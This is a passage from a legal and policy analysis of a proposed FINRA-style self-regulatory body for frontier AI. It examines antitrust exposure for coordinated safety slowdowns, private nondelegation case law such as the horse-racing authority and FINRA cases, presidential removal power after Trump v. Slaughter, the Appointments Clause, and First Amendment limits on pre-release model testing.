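Federal supervision can protect an SRO from antitrust claims, but only for conduct that the supervisor actually oversees. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for ordering its members to cut their direct telephone lines to an outside dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's order. In 1975 the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions, largely because the SEC had the power to control them and had used it. SAFA has no supervisor, so it could not claim this protection.

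Until Congress exempts safety coordination from antitrust law, Thomas would rely on a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. The act protects a company only if the government sponsors the agreement and the company obeys its terms. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used such an agreement to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

The attorney general would first have to consult the FTC's chairman and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same goal. Ferguson's doubts would therefore matter even without a new law. Congress wrote the act mainly to help the country produce what it needs for defense, and joint work on testing for cyberattacks would fit that purpose more easily than an agreement to develop less.

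The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses if the companies notify the government, but it does not make a slowdown lawful.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower exemption that would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from their models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defense bill. The exemption would reduce the legal risk of sharing warnings but would not cover an agreement to delay models.

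### The agencies' positions in late 2026

The Justice Department has been more open to the companies' concerns than Ferguson has. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said in September that the department was considering an update to 2014 guidance on sharing cyber threat information. He offered to meet any frontier developer but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

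The 2014 guidance covers technical information such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the guidance does not settle whether competitors can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A developer can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before carrying it out, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion.

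Companies have had less general guidance on cooperating with competitors since December 2024, when the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on it. The agencies began collecting comments on a replacement in early 2026. Ferguson criticized the withdrawal for leaving businesses "in the dark", so he evidently objects more to an exemption than to clearer advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026. Most of the antitrust experts in it also opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries had a long history of using safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Others feared that Congress would write an exemption that soon became outdated.

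Antitrust guidance would help developers that want to share warnings or design tests, because it would show what the federal agencies are likely to challenge. It cannot protect them fully, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

A legal requirement to slow down would carry less antitrust risk for developers than guidance or a private agreement. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period, which developers could obey without agreeing on anything among themselves. An SRO could achieve something similar by proposing a delay for the supervisor to review and approve, if its statute clearly allowed this and protected members that complied.

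## Whether the Constitution allows it

Congress can exempt an SRO from antitrust law but not from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to make laws and the president the power to execute them. If an AI SRO kept a finished model off the market, a developer that had spent a fortune on the model would have good reason to argue in court that no private body may make such a decision.

### Two coal cases

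Under the private nondelegation doctrine, private parties may exercise government power only if a public agency controls them. Two Supreme Court decisions about the coal industry define the doctrine's limits.

In 1935 Congress let part of the coal industry bind the rest. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, every other producer had to follow those limits. No official had to approve the agreement. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of their competitors.

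Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission made the decisions and the boards only assisted it. Ryan (2026) notes in a law journal article that early Congresses also relied on private people to maintain lighthouses and bring lawsuits for the government.

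The Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and a private company prepares the financial projections used to set the charge. The Court allowed this because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections, and the company makes no policy of its own.

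An AI SRO would do much more than prepare figures. It would have to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and a developer's competitors would hold nearly half the votes on most of the proposed boards. The SRO's legal defense would therefore depend on how much control its supervisor had.

### The horse-racing authority

The closest recent test of such a body comes from horse racing. In 2020 Congress authorized a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under FTC oversight. Horse owners, trainers and several states sued.

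In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against the law because the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the Authority's view. Congress quickly gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, using wording copied from the law on FINRA. The Sixth Circuit later called this a productive dialogue between the courts and Congress.

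The amendment settled the argument over rulemaking in the appeals courts, but not the one over enforcement. On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court sent back all three appeals courts' decisions and told the Sixth Circuit to reconsider its ruling in light of *Consumers' Research*.

| Appeals court | Private rulemaking, since the amendment | Private enforcement | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
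| Fifth Circuit | Lawful | Unlawful (2024, repeated in June 2026) | The court has put its ruling on hold |
| Sixth Circuit | Lawful | Lawful (2023, repeated in December 2025) | The losing states have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case |
| Eighth Circuit | Lawful | Lawful (2024) | The court has not yet issued a new decision |

Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, explains the Fifth Circuit's objection. The Authority and its contractor can investigate people, demand records, search property and impose fines without asking the FTC. The Authority can also sue for an injunction, and the FTC has no say in that. In one case, private investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had forgotten in his trailer. They fined him $5,000, and he lost 14 months of practice. The FTC declined to review the penalty.

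The FTC can review penalties, but only after the private body has investigated and held a hearing, and penalties normally stay in force during an appeal. Duncan compares this to letting car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers while the police review only the fines. If the accused party settles, the FTC may never review the case.

The Sixth Circuit considers the FTC's power over the rules sufficient because the FTC could use it to require the Authority to get approval before acting. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "yields to FTC supervision", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). Duncan replies that Congress gave enforcement to the Authority and that an agency cannot change that by writing a rule. The courts therefore disagree partly about whether a power the agency has never used counts as control.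 Congress could avoid this dispute in an AI law by writing the requirement for the supervisor's approval into the statute.

The Supreme Court may soon settle the question. As of late July, the government and the Authority had until August 28 to answer the states' petition, according to the Court's docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). *Off to the Races*, a note by the law firm FBT Gibbons (2026), reports that the Authority also planned to ask for review.

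### Expelling a brokerage

FINRA is easier to defend against a constitutional challenge than the horse-racing authority because the SEC can enforce the securities laws itself, remove FINRA's directors for cause and withdraw its recognition. Duncan used these powers to distinguish the two bodies but expressed no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional. He also noted that the older decisions in FINRA's favor had not considered a challenge to private enforcement.

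FINRA lost part of such a challenge on November 22, 2024. It was trying to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure. A D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that expelling the firm before the SEC could review the decision would probably violate the private nondelegation doctrine, as Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025) reports. FINRA could continue the proceeding, but any expulsion could not take effect until the SEC had reviewed it. The ruling led to the SEC's 2025 rule on delaying certain expulsions.

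The ruling is preliminary and narrow. According to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*, the majority noted twice that FINRA was not enforcing federal law or an SEC regulation against Alpine, which suggests that a case where FINRA was enforcing either one might end differently. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding because he thought FINRA was using executive power throughout it. Chief Justice John Roberts refused to intervene in March 2025, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

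An AI SRO would be in a weaker position than FINRA was in *Alpine*. It would enforce duties that Congress created to prevent catastrophes, so a developer could argue that its case was the more serious kind that the majority left open.

### When the body refuses to clear a model

Suppose that a statute requires every frontier model to pass the SRO's tests before release. The SRO finds that a new model gives too much help with making a dangerous virus and refuses to clear it. The developer sues. The likely result depends on what the supervisor can do:

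| Supervisor's powers | Likely result in court | Effect on speed and independence |
|---|---|---|
| None over individual decisions | The developer almost certainly wins, as in *Carter Coal* | The SRO is at its fastest and most independent |
| Can review a refusal after it takes effect | The developer has a good case, especially in the Fifth Circuit | The SRO loses little speed, but an official can reverse it |
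| Must confirm a refusal before it takes effect | The SRO has the better case | Each refusal takes longer, and the supervisor needs its own experts |
| Can also rewrite the tests | The rules are probably safe too | Officials can change a test for political reasons |
| Can also investigate, and clear or block models itself | The law is at its strongest | The SRO becomes close to an expert adviser |

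**Review before a refusal takes effect** is the most important protection. A refusal blocks only one model, whereas the brokerage in *Alpine* faced losing its whole business. But a start-up may have only one frontier model, and even a large developer could lose its lead before an appeal ended. It would be safer for Congress to impose a short waiting period on every model and let a refusal extend it only if the supervisor agreed, because the initial delay would then come from Congress rather than a private board.

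If the supervisor had 14 days to confirm a refusal after Hassabis's 30 days of testing, the process would take about six weeks, as long as the delay that Amodei called "very substantial" for Anthropic. But only refusals would need the extra 14 days. A developer whose model passed would have no reason to object, so the SRO could clear safe models quickly. For the same reason, the nondelegation doctrine protects developers from a harsh SRO much better than it protects the public from a lenient one. The supervisor would need a separate power to stop a model that the SRO had wrongly cleared.

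The statute must also settle what happens if the supervisor misses its deadline. The FCC's rules treat the private company's projections as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days, and the Supreme Court upheld that system. Judges may be less willing to treat an official's silence as approval when the decision blocks a product. But if a refusal lapsed after 14 days without the supervisor's approval, an understaffed supervisor could let a dangerous model through.

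**The power to rewrite the tests** would answer the objection that defeated the original horse-racing law, probably even with Thomas's limit on which subjects the supervisor may edit. The Fifth Circuit rejected Texas's argument that a similar limit left the FTC with too little power, because the FTC could still act for any purpose of the statute. Thomas's limit should be upheld too, as long as the supervisor could change policy on those subjects. But the same power would also let officials relax the virus test for a favored developer.

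**Direct enforcement** means the supervisor could demand records, test the model and go to court without the SRO. Thomas gives the supervisor this power, and accepts that exclusive enforcement by the SRO would raise nondelegation problems. If a court struck down the SRO's enforcement powers, direct enforcement would also let the supervisor keep enforcing the rules while Congress fixed the law.

Thomas's design still has one constitutional weakness, which is that only the board could remove its members. The SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors was among the reasons Duncan gave for treating FINRA differently. Letting the supervisor remove a board member for serious misconduct would strengthen the SRO's constitutional case but make it less independent.

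### Competitors as judges, and fines without juries

The developer might also argue that its rivals had an unfair say in the decision. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in the horse-racing case, where the district court had found no proof that the directors had financial interests in regulating their competitors. An AI SRO could not rely on a similar finding, because its industry governors would come from companies that stood to gain from the refusal. Keeping those governors out of decisions on individual models would remove most of the problem, and the SRO would lose little expertise because technical staff would run the tests.

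Fines may also conflict with the right to a jury trial. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people the SEC accuses of fraud have this right when the agency seeks civil penalties. FBT Gibbons reports that people facing the horse-racing authority's arbitration now claim it too. An AI law would avoid much of this risk if it required the supervisor to seek large fines in an ordinary federal court, though cases would move more slowly.

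Agency approval can also subject an SRO's rules to ordinary administrative law. In April 2026 a federal court in Kentucky threw out the horse-racing authority's fee formula as "arbitrary and capricious" after the racetrack company Churchill Downs sued over a bill of about $2 million. Supporters of an AI SRO hope to avoid the slow procedures that bind federal agencies, but a developer could challenge the SRO's fees or tests in the same way once the supervising agency had approved them.

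### Frazier's answer

In his Cato essay, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that the main flaw in a FINRA for AI is that the changes needed to make it constitutional could take away the speed that was the reason for having a private regulator. In the abstract of his longer paper, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts that there is a serious case for delegating power to private experts. For example, he thinks other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than they would trust the US government. But he calls the case incomplete because its supporters may overlook the constitutional barriers.

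His proposal to separate testing from punishment would also ease the constitutional problem. He writes that regulation should be "unmistakably governmental where coercion begins". Private bodies would test models, and a government agency would make any decision to block one or review it before it took effect. Between testing and blocking, a hybrid body could issue provisional certificates or recommend repairs under public criteria.

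In the example, the SRO's refusal would then be a recommendation, much like the coal boards' proposed prices in *Adkins*. This design is the most likely to survive a court challenge. Frazier may overstate the delay it would cause, since frontier developers release few models and the SRO would refuse only some of them. The loss of independence is harder to avoid, because a political appointee would decide on every disputed model.

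### The president and the private board

That appointee now has less protection from dismissal by the president. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's firing of the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) explains that the Court voted 6–3 to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect some commissioners from dismissal. The president no longer has to give a reason for removing the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

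The ruling applies well beyond the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that members of at least eight independent agencies had sued over their removal. The Court left some room for exceptions. Roberts acknowledged that not every office Congress creates has executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. An AI regulator that could stop a product would have difficulty qualifying for an exception.

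Thomas concludes that the SEC, the Commerce Department and any new agency would all answer to the president, so a supervisor's formal independence no longer matters. He would rely instead on the independence of the SRO's private board, which he describes as "beyond presidential removal power". This argument for an SRO is new because Congress could have tried to create an independent AI commission instead before *Slaughter*.

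The reasoning in *Slaughter* also works against him. Texas Standard quotes Roberts as writing that "Subordinates who exercise the President’s power are subject to removal by him". If the SRO's governors used executive power, a court might decide that the president could remove them or that they could not have that power at all. If they only advised the supervisor, the president could not remove them but could replace the supervisor to get a different result.

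A private board would still offer some protection. The White House could not dismiss the SRO's chief scientist the way it dismissed CAISI's director in April, and the statute could require a supervisor that overruled the SRO to publish its reasons. Thomas's structure can therefore protect the experts and their findings better than it protects the final decision.

### Whether governors are federal officers

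The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint "officers of the United States", and the most senior ones also need the Senate's consent. In Thomas's plan, the companies and the sitting governors would choose the governors, subject to the supervisor's veto, and neither the president nor a department head would appoint them.

A body that is called private can still count as part of the government under the Constitution. Congress had declared that the audit regulator was not part of the government, but both sides in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) agreed that it was for constitutional purposes and that its board members were officers. The SEC could remove them only for cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court held that these two layers of protection left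 the president with too little control, and it let the SEC remove board members at will.

The change left the PCAOB's fees and high salaries in place, but it led to turnover in the board's leadership after presidential elections. The SEC removed the board's chair in June 2021, a few months after a new president took office. In July 2025, after the next change of president, another chair resigned at the SEC's request.

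Members of Thomas's board would get their seats differently from members of the PCAOB. Under a 1995 Supreme Court decision about Amtrak, a corporation is part of the government if the government creates it by special law for public purposes and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit applied that test to the horse-racing authority and found the authority private, so its directors did not have to meet the appointment rules. The same reasoning supports Thomas's plan, though Congress would be wise not to use his option of naming the first independent governors itself.

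Critics say this test is the wrong one. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the test should be whether directors hold significant federal power in a continuing position. Otherwise, Congress could escape constitutional limits by giving government power to a corporation.

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets and limited government, goes further. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law without a single properly appointed officer. He argues that an AI version would have the same defect because "the presidency can't be privatized", and that FINRA also denies the firms it regulates the full protection of the Bill of Rights. The foundation made its appointments argument in a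 brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC* in July.

Morgan treats as settled a position that courts have not accepted. FINRA and its predecessor have operated since 1939, and the *Alpine* majority did not stop FINRA's ordinary work. But *Slaughter* shows that the current Court will overturn a very old arrangement to protect presidential control, so Congress should not rely on FINRA's age. The simplest precaution is to have the supervisor appoint the body's governors, as the SEC appoints the PCAOB's board. That would answer Morgan's main objection but give up the independence that Thomas wants.

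### Pre-release approval and free speech

A developer could also challenge the tests under the First Amendment, whether an SRO or an agency ran them. Courts have not decided whether releasing a model is speech. The First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers publish and what people write with a model's help. It is less likely to protect a model's trained parameters, the numbers a computer uses to run it.

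Even if releasing a model counts as speech, the government can restrict it for reasons unrelated to its message. A test of whether a model can break into a power company's network would need to serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary, while a test of the model's political opinions would face a far stricter standard. The administration has requested money for CAISI to promote AI that protects "American values", which shows how a safety test could come to cover political opinions.

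The developer might argue that the approval requirement is a prior restraint, a rule that makes a speaker get permission before speaking. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly, go to court and carry the burden of proof. A statute with short deadlines and prompt access to a judge would therefore be easier to defend against a free speech claim as well as a nondelegation claim.

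### What the president can do alone

An executive order could not create the SRO in the example. The SEC's authority over self-regulatory bodies covers securities exchanges, associations of brokers and similar organizations, and Congress has never extended it to AI developers. Courts also expect clear authority from Congress before an agency takes control of a major part of the economy. If an order told developers to join a body under the SEC, a court would probably strike it down for lack of that authority, without having to consider the private nondelegation doctrine.

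The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 is another obstacle. It bars federal agencies from setting up a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically authorizes it. In 1997 the FCC had two non-profit corporations created to run subsidies for schools, libraries and rural health care. The next year the GAO concluded that the FCC had no authority to do this. The FCC merged both into the private company that the Supreme Court later considered in *Consumers' Research*.

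Companies can found a body themselves, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do with SAFA. Officials could then use its test results as advice, but they could not agree in advance to follow its verdicts, because the D.C. Circuit held in 2004 that an agency generally needs permission from Congress to delegate its decisions to an outside party.

The administration could still sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act or make certification a condition of federal contracts. Hoefer would start this way. In the Washington Examiner, he calls compulsory membership "the constitutional hinge". His principle is to "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". A voluntary body could not force anyone to obey, which would avoid most of the constitutional problems but leave the developer in the example free to release its model anyway.
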